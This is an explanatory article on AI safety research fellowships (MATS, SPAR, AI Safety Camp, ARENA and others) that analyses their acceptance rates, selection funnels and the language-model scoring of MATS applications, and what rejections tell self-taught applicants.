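# What applying to AI safety research programs tells a self-taught applicant

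## The programs and what an applicant hopes to learn from them

AI safety research programs are short placements, mostly one to six months long, in which newcomers work on a research project under someone more experienced. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One part of it, AI alignment, deals with making these systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Participants come from doctorates, software jobs and self-study, which is unusually easy in this field because so much of the material is free. According to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), ARENA, a London bootcamp for engineers moving into alignment, puts its full curriculum online, so people who don't attend can work through it at home.

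People who learn from the free material get no expert feedback on their research. A doctoral student has a supervisor who reads drafts and reviewers who reject weak papers. Someone learning alone can see whether the code runs, but has only their own opinion on whether the question was worth asking or the result is believable. MATS, the best known of the programs, recommends posting work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites, to get feedback. That helps some people, but commenting is voluntary, and a post may get no replies because it is weak or because readers are busy. Even people admitted to MATS had lacked mentors and collaborators. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants about obstacles to their careers, these two were among those that shrank most during the program.

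Applying seems to offer a self-taught applicant an honest outside judgment, because a stranger has to reach a decision, can compare them with other applicants, and has no reason to be kind. That judgment might improve the applicant's *calibration*, meaning how well their beliefs about their own ability match the truth. Suppose two learners have spent a year on the same free courses, and a perfect examiner would place both in the middle of that season's applicants. The first is overconfident. She thinks she belongs in the top tenth, and may leave a job for independent research that will go badly. The second is underconfident. He thinks he belongs in the bottom tenth and never applies. The examiner's grade would lower her estimate and raise his. It is harder to say whether the result of a real application resembles that grade, and the answer depends a good deal on who does the judging.

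### The main programs

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is mostly in person, in Berkeley and London. Its fellows work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks. Each joins a *stream*, a research project or group led by one or more mentors, and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS planned its summer 2026 cohort for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, many of them from AI companies and established safety groups. Fellows get a stipend, housing and a computing budget, and can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Since autumn 2026 MATS has run three cohorts a year, so rejected applicants can soon try again.

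SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, asks for much less. It is remote and part-time, at 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, and it offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. It does not require prior research experience. SPAR leaves selection entirely to the mentors, who write the application questions, choose the mentees, and may take nobody if no one suits. It looks for mentors with about the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a past MATS participant, so the person judging an application may be only a few years ahead of the applicant.

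AI Safety Camp runs online teams for about three months from January. Project leads propose the projects, the organisers help them improve their plans, and each lead reads the applications and picks a team. One year of a doctorate or an earlier program of this kind is enough experience to lead a research project. The organisers describe the camp as learning by doing and advertise it partly as a place for people to "try their fit". One former project lead, commenting on the camp's fundraising page, thought he would have been too inexperienced to lead a SPAR project, whereas AI Safety Camp had judged him largely on his idea.

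Several other programs draw on the same pool of applicants. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* is a funded five-month program in Berkeley with separate streams for empirical research and for strategy and governance. In Britain, according to cleverhack's listing, LASR Labs has small teams in London work on a 13-week project that ends in publication, and the ERA fellowship runs for 10 weeks in Cambridge and covers both governance and technical work. Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers), which starts with a week together in the UK and continues remotely with a mentor. Pivotal is another mentored fellowship. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), compared its project list with those of MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp after some months of applying "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". ARENA differs slightly from the others because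 it teaches skills for four or five weeks and doesn't aim to produce research.

### From form to decision

The larger programs use much the same application process. Applicants first submit a form with a résumé or answers to background questions, short essays and often the names of referees. After an initial screen rejects those who clearly fall short, the rest take tests. These may include a *work test*, which is a task that imitates the job, such as a take-home experiment or a research proposal. Mentors then read the remaining applications and interview some of the applicants before a final decision.

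MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026 and scheduled offers for early to mid-November. Applicants on the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models, took one or two standard assessments before they could apply to particular streams. Applicants on the other tracks went straight to the streams. Mentors then ranked the people they wanted, applicants ranked the streams, and a matching process combined the two lists. MARS used a shorter process in 2025. In Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Participant Application*, the organisers said applicants might face a test, written assignment or interview before mentors made their selections, with final decisions about four weeks after the deadline. At SPAR and AI Safety Camp, the mentor or project lead does most of the selection alone.

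So the stage at which an application fails determines whose opinion the applicant has received. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's records, reports that in the summer 2026 round of MATS a language model graded the first screen, and language models scored the materials of those who passed it. On the empirical track, MATS combined these scores into a single *composite score* that decided which applicants mentors would see. Applicants rejected before that point had learned how a model applied a rubric to their file, but ordinarily no alignment researcher had weighed their ideas.

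### Skill, fit and places

Even when a mentor does read the application, the decision mixes three things, and only one of them is the applicant's present skill.

Selection also depends on fit with the mentor's project. MATS listed an agent foundations stream (mathematical and philosophical work on when people can justifiably trust AI systems) whose mentor rated fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A second stream, on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, asked for solid Python skills. A good mathematician with little programming experience is a plausible choice for the first and a poor one for the second. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), an applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort reports being rejected by Astra, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of nine MATS streams. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. If the nine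 streams had judged only skill, their decisions should not have differed that much. Fit is not the whole explanation, though, because the applicant wrote separate answers for each stream and thought some of that effort was badly spent.

The number of places doesn't depend on the applicant. Mentors can rank as many people as they like, but MATS can only house and pay so many. In summer 2026 mentors ranked 189 applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS allotted extra places partly on outside advisers' ratings of the mentors. It added fewer places than it had hoped and took 77 people. At AI Safety Camp, capacity has depended on donations. The organisers told donors that $40,000 would pay for an 11th edition with 25 projects and $70,000 for one with 35, so whether an applicant near the cut-off got in could depend on how much money they raised.

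An applicant is therefore rejected if any one of the three goes badly. This makes a rejection weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is if one hypothesis about the applicant is true than if another is. Estimating this ratio takes records of who applied, how they scored, whom mentors chose and how those people then did.

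### The analysis of MATS records

*MATS fellow selection* is a set of 31 short reports on one program, generated on 10 May 2026. The reports are in four parts and cover five cohorts of applicants, numbered 6.0 to 10.0, the last of which is summer 2026. The data include applications, mentors' ratings of fellows, reviews of fellows' work, alumni publications and a 2025 alumni survey. The stated purpose was to help design selection for the next cohort, in autumn 2026.

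The 31 reports are unsigned and sit on a general-purpose web host, separate from the MATS site. MATS doesn't mention them on its application pages and doesn't appear to have announced them elsewhere. They still look like internal work for the program, because an outsider would have trouble getting mentors' private ratings, and their account of the summer cohort (about 120 fellows and 100 mentors) matches what MATS has published. AI tools very likely helped produce them, since the method notes in one report, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, cite a "project memory" and "CLAUDE.md", a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. It is unclear whether MATS meant outside readers to see any of this.

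The figures need some care, both because of that origin and because the text and the tables sometimes disagree. According to the text of the report on the composite score, the lowest three-fifths of empirical applicants "essentially never" reached the mentors, but in the table 16, 30 and 31 percent of those three groups did. According to the text of *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, applications explain under 25 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, but this appears directly beneath a table that gives 34 percent for one cohort and 26 percent for another. The tables are the safer guide because they come straight from the records, but they can be wrong too. Before the main work began, the analyst found a software fault that would have silently emptied the column showing which applicants the streams had ranked.

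The records have other limits. Mentors had rated only 76 to 106 fellows per cohort, and each calculation linking those ratings to applications uses 55 to 71 people. Cohort 10.0 had only just begun and had no ratings, so its main outcome is whether an applicant was *ranked*, meaning placed on at least one stream's list of wanted applicants, whether or not an offer followed. The analyst ran many comparisons without statistically correcting for chance findings, and relied instead on results recurring from cohort to cohort. The alumni survey reached 123 volunteers, who probably did better than average. Nobody can observe a fellow's quality directly, as the analyst concedes in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, so mentors' ratings and later papers stand in for it.

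### Measuring a selection process

Two terms from statistics and hiring research are used to judge selection. *Reliability* is how consistently two selectors, or one selector on two occasions, would reach the same decision. If two mentors each pick five people from the same twenty applications and agree on four, their reliability is high. If they agree on one, they have done about as well as if they had picked at random. *Validity* is how well a selection score predicts the later performance it is meant to predict. The top scorers on a valid test tend to become the fellows whom mentors rate highest. A process can be reliable without being valid. For example, a computer that marks a coding test will give the same code the same mark every time, even if the marks are a poor predictor of research ability.

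MATS gave summer 2026 applicants a two-part research test. *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a rank correlation of about 0.64 between the two parts, meaning they ranked applicants in broadly similar order. *Rank correlation* measures agreement between two orderings, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (identical).

*AUC* suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unselected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. For cohort 9.0, the tables in *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* give an AUC of 0.78 for how well scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who received an offer. But among the 71 fellows from that cohort with both a test score and a mentor's rating, the rank correlation between the two was +0.02.

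Part of that collapse may come from *range restriction*, the weakening of a correlation when it is measured only among people who already passed the filter. Height predicts who could play professional basketball much better than it predicts which professional scores most, because nearly all professionals are tall. MATS had the same problem when it compared applicants' composite scores with their results on a take-home test designed by outside researchers. The rank correlation among the 87 applicants who took the test was only +0.05, but *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* points out that all 87 had already cleared several hurdles, which left little spread in the scores.

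The filter can also inflate a figure. Across all 1,683 empirical applicants in summer 2026, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether a stream would rank them. Among the 791 who got as far as applying to streams, the AUC was 0.68. The first figure is too high because applicants excluded because of their score had almost no chance of appearing on a mentor's list, so the score partly caused the outcome it was predicting. The analyst considers the second figure a fairer test, but it measures only how well the score sorts people who have mostly done well on it already. The records don't show how many of the other applicants mentors would have wanted, because the mentors did not read their applications.

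## Acceptance rates and what they count

An *acceptance rate* is the number of offers a program makes divided by the number of applications it receives. It is often the first thing applicants learn about a program's selection. Because it is an average over everyone who applied, it can be very different from any one applicant's chance of getting in. Programs also count applications in different ways.

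### The MATS funnel in summer 2026

MATS has the most detailed count. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7 percent) got offers.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all who applied | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
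| Test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

The other 2,077 people missed out for different reasons. The first screen removed 212 who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. MATS then cut another 1,187 to reduce the pool to a size that mentors could review. Mentors left 615 of the remaining 804 off all their lists. MATS put the last 63, whom mentors wanted, on a waiting list. So only about a tenth of the unsuccessful applicants failed a fixed standard. For most of the others, the result depended partly on who else had applied and how much time and space the program had.

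Applicants chose one or more research tracks on the first form. The offer rate was 6.4 percent for those who chose the empirical track, 5.4 percent for technical governance, 5.2 percent for theory, 3.8 percent for policy and strategy, and 2.2 percent for compute infrastructure. MATS counts an offer under every track the person chose, so the offers per track add up to 186 although only 126 people got one. The 5.2 percent for theory is therefore not the chance of joining a theory stream, since some people who chose theory and got an offer may have gone to empirical streams.

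A cleaner comparison is between the 1,683 applicants who chose the empirical track and the 520 who did not. Mentors ranked similar shares of the two groups, 8.7 percent of the empirical applicants and 8.1 percent of the others. But MATS made offers to 73 percent of the ranked empirical applicants and only 45 percent of the other ranked applicants (19 of 42). Applicants outside the empirical track ended up on the waiting list much more often. Their streams may have had fewer places, though the records don't include the number of places per stream.

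### People who start and people who finish

For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3 percent of those who entered the first stage and about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. Both figures are based on the same offers, so nearly two in five of the people who began did not finish. For someone who knows they will finish, 7 percent is the better starting estimate.

Mixing the two counts can reverse a trend. The 5.7 percent for 2026 leaves out people who abandoned the form, so the 7 percent for 2025 is a closer match than the 4.3 percent. On that count MATS became harder to get into, whereas comparing with the 4.3 percent would suggest it became easier. Even the closer comparison is rough, because MATS stopped most applicants before the last stage in 2026, so "completed every stage" no longer describes the same kind of group. Dividing the 126 offers by the 804 people who reached the mentors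 gives almost 16 percent.

Despite these problems, it is fairly clear that the acceptance rate has fallen over the longer term. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. It is unclear whether that figure counts people who started or people who finished, but the drop since then is large either way.

The applicant pool grew unevenly over the years that followed. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6.0, then 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0 in summer 2026 (including seven duplicates). The last increase, of 71 percent, was partly deliberate. MATS recruited more applicants than mentors could review because it planned to cut some by score.

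A larger applicant pool lowers a given person's chance of acceptance only if the new applicants are competitive. If none of them were, the published rate would fall while a strong applicant's chance stayed the same. The little evidence available suggests that at least some were competitive. The share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20 percent in cohort 6.0 to 28 percent in cohort 9.0. It appears to drop to 8 percent in cohort 10.0, but the education categories for that round add up to only 75 percent, so the records are probably missing many applicants' degrees.

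Acceptance rates also count applications, but applicants want to know what share of people get in. Suppose one person gets into the first program she tries and another is rejected by ten. The programs have made one offer for eleven applications, an acceptance rate of 9 percent, although half of the people got in. Every pool includes some people who have already applied to several other programs, and their repeated applications lower the rates.

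### What SPAR's rates show

Applicants to SPAR apply to individual projects, and SPAR counts them as accepted if any one mentor takes them. SPAR's *Advice for applying* lists fall 2025 acceptance rates of 13 percent for people who applied to one or two projects, 20 percent for three to five, and 33 percent for six to ten. SPAR recommends applying to as many projects as time and energy allow.

That is probably sensible advice, but the figures support it less well than they seem to. People chose how many applications to send. Those who sent eight may have had more free time, more commitment, or skills that suited more of the projects, and they might have beaten the average with only two. Suppose, for example, that strong applicants get a place 40 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent of the time, however many projects they try. Suppose also that strong applicants make up a tenth of the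 people who try one or two projects, a third of those who try three to five, and just over three-quarters of those who try six to ten. The rates would then be 13, 20 and 33 percent, even though the extra applications improved nobody's chances.

Extra applications surely help somewhat, since each one puts the applicant in front of another mentor, but they seem to help less than simple multiplication would suggest. If every application had the same separate chance of success, the 13 percent acceptance rate for people who sent one or two would mean roughly 9 percent per application. About half of the people who sent eight should then have got in, but only a third did. Perhaps their later choices fitted them less well, or they spent less time on each application. SPAR stresses that mentors evaluate each application independently, but the results can still be correlated, because all the mentors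 are judging the same person and what puts off one may well put off another.

An applicant's chances also depend heavily on the project. In fall 2025, applications per project ranged from five to 249. SPAR had expected to accept over 200 people for more than 80 projects, or two to three per project. At that average, the most popular project would have accepted about 1 percent of its applicants and the least popular about half, if its mentor found enough of the five suitable.

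### Rates at the other programs

ARENA, the London bootcamp, publishes its application numbers after each round, although they don't always agree with each other. It counted 571 applications for the round of May and June 2026. The summary of its report gives 30 offers, but a later passage gives 35 people selected, eight of whom could not attend. The acceptance rate is therefore 5.3 percent counting offers, 6.1 percent counting people selected, or 4.7 percent counting only the 27 who started. For the January 2026 round, ARENA selected 34 people from about 370 applications, or 9 percent, not including four others it admitted because they had impressed it in earlier rounds. The two rounds before that drew about 330 and 280 applications, so applications roughly doubled while the class stayed at around 30.

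Pivotal Research says it typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants and that similar programs accept 1 to 5 percent. These figures come from its call for a London cohort of about 25 fellows in summer 2026. It had earlier estimated 3.5 percent for a calculator meant to help people decide whether to apply.

ERA, the Cambridge program, says in *About the Fellowship* that it invites about the top 20 percent of applicants to a first interview, but it gives no overall acceptance rate. yeedrag, a blogger who applied to seven programs in one season, recalled that about 20 percent of applicants reached ERA's second round, 3 percent reached the final round and 1 percent received an offer. The first figure matches ERA's own, which is some reason to trust the other two. The same blogger gives acceptance rates of about 18 percent for SPAR in fall 2025, which fits SPAR's own figures, and about 8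 percent for a MATS round, which the blogger had only heard from others.

Several well-known programs do not appear to have published an acceptance rate for 2025 or 2026, including Constellation's Astra, Anthropic's fellows program for outside researchers, LASR Labs' London teams and AI Safety Camp. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also gives none in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Constellation reports that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort went on to work in the field, and LASR Labs reports that 90 percent of its alumni did, but these figures don't help estimate how many people applied.

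| Program and round | Acceptance rate | What the offers are divided by | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | Completed first-stage applications | The program's |
| MATS, winter 2026 | About 8% | Not stated | One applicant's, from hearsay |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% | People who entered the first stage | The program's |
| MATS, summer 2025 | About 7% | People who completed every stage | The program's |
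| SPAR, fall 2025 | 13%, 20%, 33% | People who applied to 1–2, 3–5 or 6–10 projects | The program's |
| SPAR, fall 2025 | About 18% | Not stated | One applicant's |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 5.3% or 6.1% | Applications | The program's |
| ARENA, January 2026 | About 9% | Applications | The program's |
| Pivotal, 2026 | About 3% (earlier estimate 3.5%) | Applications | The program's |
| ERA, 2025–26 season | About 1% | Not stated | One applicant's |
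| Astra, Anthropic Fellows, LASR Labs, GovAI, AI Safety Camp | None published | – | – |

### From an average to a personal chance

A program that accepts 5 percent of its applicants gives some of them a better chance than others. Summer 2026 records from MATS show how uneven the chances were on the empirical track. The table below divides that track's applicants into fifths by composite score, which largely determined whom mentors saw. The last column, calculated from the two before it, covers only people who got as far as applying to streams.

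| Fifth by composite score | Applicants | Reached the mentors' stage | Ranked by at least one stream | Ranked, among those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 336 | 16.4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 29.7% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle | 337 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 57.9% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Mentors ranked 8.7 percent of these applicants overall, but only about 2 percent of those in the lowest three-fifths. Two-thirds of the applicants they ranked came from the highest fifth, though 71 percent of that fifth went unranked. The commentary in the analysis puts the top tenth's chance of being ranked at roughly 60 to 70 percent. That can't be right, because it would mean at least 100 ranked applicants in the top tenth alone, and the whole top fifth had 97.

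Part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table exists because the score helped decide who reached the mentors. Among applicants who reached them, the top fifth did about five times as well as the bottom fifth, compared with about thirty times across the whole pool. The fivefold gap is probably a better guide to how closely the mentors' opinions followed the score, but it is also uncertain, because only about 55 people from the lowest fifth reached the mentors, who ranked three of them. MATS had moved some applicants forward by special decision, so these 55 may have had strengths that the score missed.

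The table would give someone deciding whether to apply a much better estimate than the overall rate does, but only if they knew which fifth they belonged to, and a self-taught applicant is usually applying partly to find that out. If they guessed, an overconfident learner would look in the bottom row and an underconfident one in the top row, and both would get a wrong number that looked precise.

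Published acceptance rates also don't show which programs are hardest for a particular person to get into. The blogger yeedrag got offers from ERA, which supposedly accepts 1 percent of applicants, and from Astra, but was rejected by MATS, which supposedly accepts 8 percent, and by MARS, the Cambridge program. Pivotal tells applicants that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than their general background, and a program-wide rate can't reflect that match.

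### Too few people, or too many

Low acceptance rates have caused some resentment, because the same organisations keep announcing that the field is short of people. In its call for autumn 2026 applications, MATS described reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". AnonSoothsayer, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of these programs advertise, complains of getting constant invitations to apply, only to hear afterwards that "there were just too many of you applying". The commenter says organisations waste hours of doubtful candidates' time by urging them to apply when the organisations have no intention of considering them, and should state their real requirements. AnonSoothsayer also argues that an organisation isn't short of talent if it gets even one qualified candidate for a supposedly critical job and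 leaves the job open for lack of "fit".

The usual reply is that the field is short of senior people. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lack experienced researchers who can supervise junior ones. This makes the organisations extremely selective and shuts out promising newcomers. Automation adds to the problem by raising the standard a human has to meet. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reaches much the same view of technical research, which it finds has a good supply of young researchers but too few people to mentor them. Money is the other limit. By AnonSoothsayer's own account, heads of organisations say when pressed that they would love to take everyone eligible but don't have the funding.

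The reply is consistent with the facts, and it explains how a field can be short of people and still turn most applicants away. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an advertisement that tells beginners about a talent shortage naturally gives them the impression that the field is short of beginners.

The MATS figures give a rough idea of how much capacity matters. A *near miss* is an applicant whom the program judged good enough but did not admit, usually for lack of places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) recommends a separate rejection letter for this group. In summer 2026 MATS had 63 clear near misses, the people on its waiting list. Admitting them all would have raised the acceptance rate from 5.7 to 8.6 percent, so a shortage of places for near misses explains few of the rejections. Many more people were rejected because mentors had limited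 time to read applications. MATS cut 1,187 applicants who had met the minimum standard for this reason, and some of them would presumably have impressed a mentor.

MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026. It is short of mentors it rates highly, and of money to house and pay more fellows, more than it is short of people willing to mentor.

AnonSoothsayer's argument about the hours applicants lose is stronger. Three-fifths of the empirical applicants in summer 2026 had, on average, about a 2 percent chance of appearing on any mentor's list. Clearer requirements might have saved some of them the effort, but might also have discouraged people who underrate themselves, including some who would have scored in the top fifth. An open invitation to apply when in doubt mainly helps people who underrate themselves.

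## How written applications are scored

MATS rejected 1,399 of 2,203 applicants to its summer 2026 cohort before the mentors' stage, and language models graded the written material used in most of those decisions. No other AI safety program appears to have published comparable records, so this round is the best available evidence of how such grading works.

### From résumé to score

According to *Applying to MATS* (2026), the program's post for prospective applicants, most people finished the form in one to two hours. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose research tracks. A language model checked each form against a minimum standard, and MATS rejected 212 people at this stage. The model also rated how well each applicant suited particular streams, on a four-step scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Mentors later saw these ratings but made their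 own decisions.

MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream that person applied to. The model recommended advancing the applicant in 91 percent of them. Mentors later ranked the applicant in 257 pairings, and the model had recommended advancing 251 of those, or 98 percent. Advancing 91 percent of all pairings at random would have included about 91 percent of the ranked ones. The strength of the recommendation was more informative. Mentors ranked the applicant in 5.9 percent of the "strong advance" pairings, 2.1 percent of the "lean advance" ones and 0.7 percent of those the model advised against. These differences may slightly overstate how well the labels predict rankings, since mentors could see the labels when they chose.

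If an applicant met the minimum standard, a language model then marked their application against a set of rubrics. One step sorted each skill or topic on the résumé into one of three levels, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*. "Familiar" meant the applicant had come across the subject but gave no evidence of using it. "Applied" meant a concrete use in a project or job, and "expert" meant long experience with strong evidence, such as publications. The full rubric used these levels and other material to give marks for research skills, machine-learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills.

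MATS combined the five marks on the empirical track as follows:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience relates directly to the streams they chose, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The composite score ranges from 0 to 4.

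Suppose an applicant scores 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Their technical execution score is 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3. Their composite score then depends only on relevance.

| Experience relative to chosen streams | Research part | Technical part | Soft-skills part | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.500 | 0.805 | 0.450 | 2.76 |
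| Adjacent | 1.275 | 0.805 | 0.450 | 2.53 |
| Distant | 0.900 | 0.805 | 0.450 | 2.16 |

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives a mean composite score of 2.46 for the 791 empirical applicants who reached mentors and 1.78 for the 892 who didn't. This applicant would therefore score above the average for those who reached mentors if their experience is direct or adjacent, and below it if their experience is distant.

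MATS doesn't appear to have published the cut-off, which is different from the average. Two groups that MATS let through by special routes, although their scores alone would not have advanced them, give some idea of where it lay. One group of 133 people averaged 2.22, and another of 14 averaged 2.55. So an applicant with the same skills would probably have failed with a score of 2.16 and passed with 2.76, while 2.53 was close enough to the cut-off to go either way.

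The discount is largest for people with the most research experience. Moving from direct to distant lowers the score of someone with a research mark of 1 by only 0.2 points, but it lowers the score of someone with a 4 by as much as 0.8. A good physicist or biologist who has taught herself alignment in the evenings therefore loses a lot of points, and raising her soft-skills mark by a full step would add back only 0.15.

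Raising or lowering the research mark by one step moves the composite by 0.5 when the experience is direct, while the gap between the two group averages is 0.68. MATS doesn't appear to have measured how often the model gives a file the same mark when it scores it twice.

### The choice of weights

MATS chose the composite weights by judgment. Its *Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would have best predicted the mentors' decisions, using data on 480 applicants, 65 of whom mentors ranked.

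| Attribute | Weight MATS used | Weight fitted to mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills (after relevance) | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

The fitted weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, and that probably overstates the gain because the analyst tested them on the same 480 people used to fit them. Giving all five attributes equal weight did as well as MATS's own weights, so the exact weights hardly matter for the program.

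The choice of weights can matter a great deal to one applicant. Suppose two people both score 2 for research skills, with direct experience, and 2 for soft skills. The first is an engineer who scores 4 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering and 1 for mathematics. The second is a mathematician who scores 1 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering and 4 for mathematics. Under MATS's weights, the engineer's total is 2.39 and the mathematician's is 1.97. Under the fitted weights, the engineer drops to 1.91 and the mathematician rises to 2.47.

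Mentors may still care about machine-learning engineering, even though its weight is zero. The weight is zero partly because the fitted value was slightly negative and the analyst rounded it up. The three technical marks also probably overlap, and everyone in the sample had already reached the mentors, often with the help of a good engineering mark.

### How well the score predicts mentors' choices

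Most of the composite's AUC of 0.82 across the whole empirical pool comes from the cut that decided which applicants reached mentors. Suppose MATS had given each of the 1,683 applicants a random number, sent the 791 highest to mentors, and the mentors had picked 147 of them without seeing the numbers. The random number would have had an AUC of about 0.79, because each of the 892 people it excluded would count as a correct prediction. This isn't an exact benchmark, since the real cut was looser and let some low scorers through. But 0.82 is so close to 0.79 that it is weak evidence that the composite predicts mentors' choices.

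Range restriction lowers the AUC of 0.68 (give or take about 0.05) among applicants who reached mentors, so the score would probably do somewhat better at sorting the full applicant pool. MATS also found that high scorers tended to appear on more streams' lists, though the rank correlation was only 0.25.

For the policy and governance tracks, MATS used a separate rubric that replaced the empirical rubric's mark for technical execution with one for analytical communication. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports AUCs of 0.71 for policy and strategy and 0.75 for technical governance. The policy figure covers all 445 people who chose that track, so it is probably inflated in the same way as the 0.82.

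It is harder to say whether a person would grade better than the model. The analyst reran the résumé-sorting step on two earlier cohorts and counted each fellow's familiar, applied and expert items. These counts explained 5 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in cohort 8.0 and 6 percent in cohort 9.0, while four scores based on human review explained 16 and 18 percent. This suggests that counting the skills on a résumé is a poor substitute for having someone read it. However, the comparison rests on 86 and 59 fellows and leaves out the five marks that the full rubric produces.

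### The floor that the table doesn't show

In MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, the analyst recommends that MATS automatically reject anyone whose composite is in roughly the lowest 30 to 40 percent of those who now reach mentors, because applicants in the bottom several tenths "essentially never get ranked". The report's table covers 575 empirical applicants who had reached the mentors. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

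| Tenth by composite score | Applicants | Share ranked | Number ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 58 | 19.0% | 11 |
| Second | 59 | 6.8% | 4 |
| Third | 56 | 30.4% | 17 |
| Fourth | 62 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Fifth | 53 | 28.3% | 15 |
| Sixth | 61 | 16.4% | 10 |
| Seventh | 53 | 26.4% | 14 |
| Eighth | 58 | 27.6% | 16 |
| Ninth | 57 | 35.1% | 20 |
| Highest | 58 | 37.9% | 22 |

There was no score below which mentors stopped wanting applicants. They ranked 19 percent of applicants in the lowest-scoring tenth, and the 30 percent they ranked in the third-lowest tenth was a larger share than in the seventh or eighth. Rejecting everyone who scored below the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 applicants mentors wanted, about a quarter.

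Among applicants who had reached mentors, those with higher scores were still more likely to be ranked. Mentors ranked 29 percent of the upper half and 17 percent of the lower half, so applicants with low scores still had a real chance. But they ranked only one of the 62 applicants in the fourth tenth. That is so far below the neighbouring tenths that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the analyst doesn't offer another explanation. Perhaps the special routes brought unusual groups of people into particular parts of the range.

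Mentors also wanted some applicants who scored below the line but reached them by special routes. MATS added the 133 people who averaged 2.22 because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Fifteen of them were candidates for a separate selection process. Mentors ranked 13 of the other 118, or 11 percent, compared with 19 percent of everyone who reached them. These 118 weren't typical of the people below the line, since the model had picked them out as good fits.

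### Referees and engagement with the field

The form had room for two referees. A language model sorted them by employer, but this label didn't affect the score. Mentors could read the references. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 percent of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of the other applicants.

This is a large difference, and self-taught applicants are the least likely to have such a referee. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the reference itself. Applicants with a referee at a safety organisation have usually worked with that person, so they also have relevant experience. The mentor may also know the referee and trust their opinion. The evidence that these referees predict later performance is weak. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in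 cohort 9.0, mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 to the 32 fellows with a safety-organisation referee and 7.31 to the 54 without. Once the analyst took the reviewers' scores into account, knowing about the referee did not help predict the mentor's rating.

Such a referee wasn't required either, since 140 of the 189 people mentors ranked had none. The table shows that mentors ranked 12.2 percent of applicants with a referee from a government or policy organisation and 8.3 percent of those without one, although the analyst writes that applicants with these referees did worse. Only applicants with referees from industries outside AI were ranked at a clearly lower rate, 4.4 percent.

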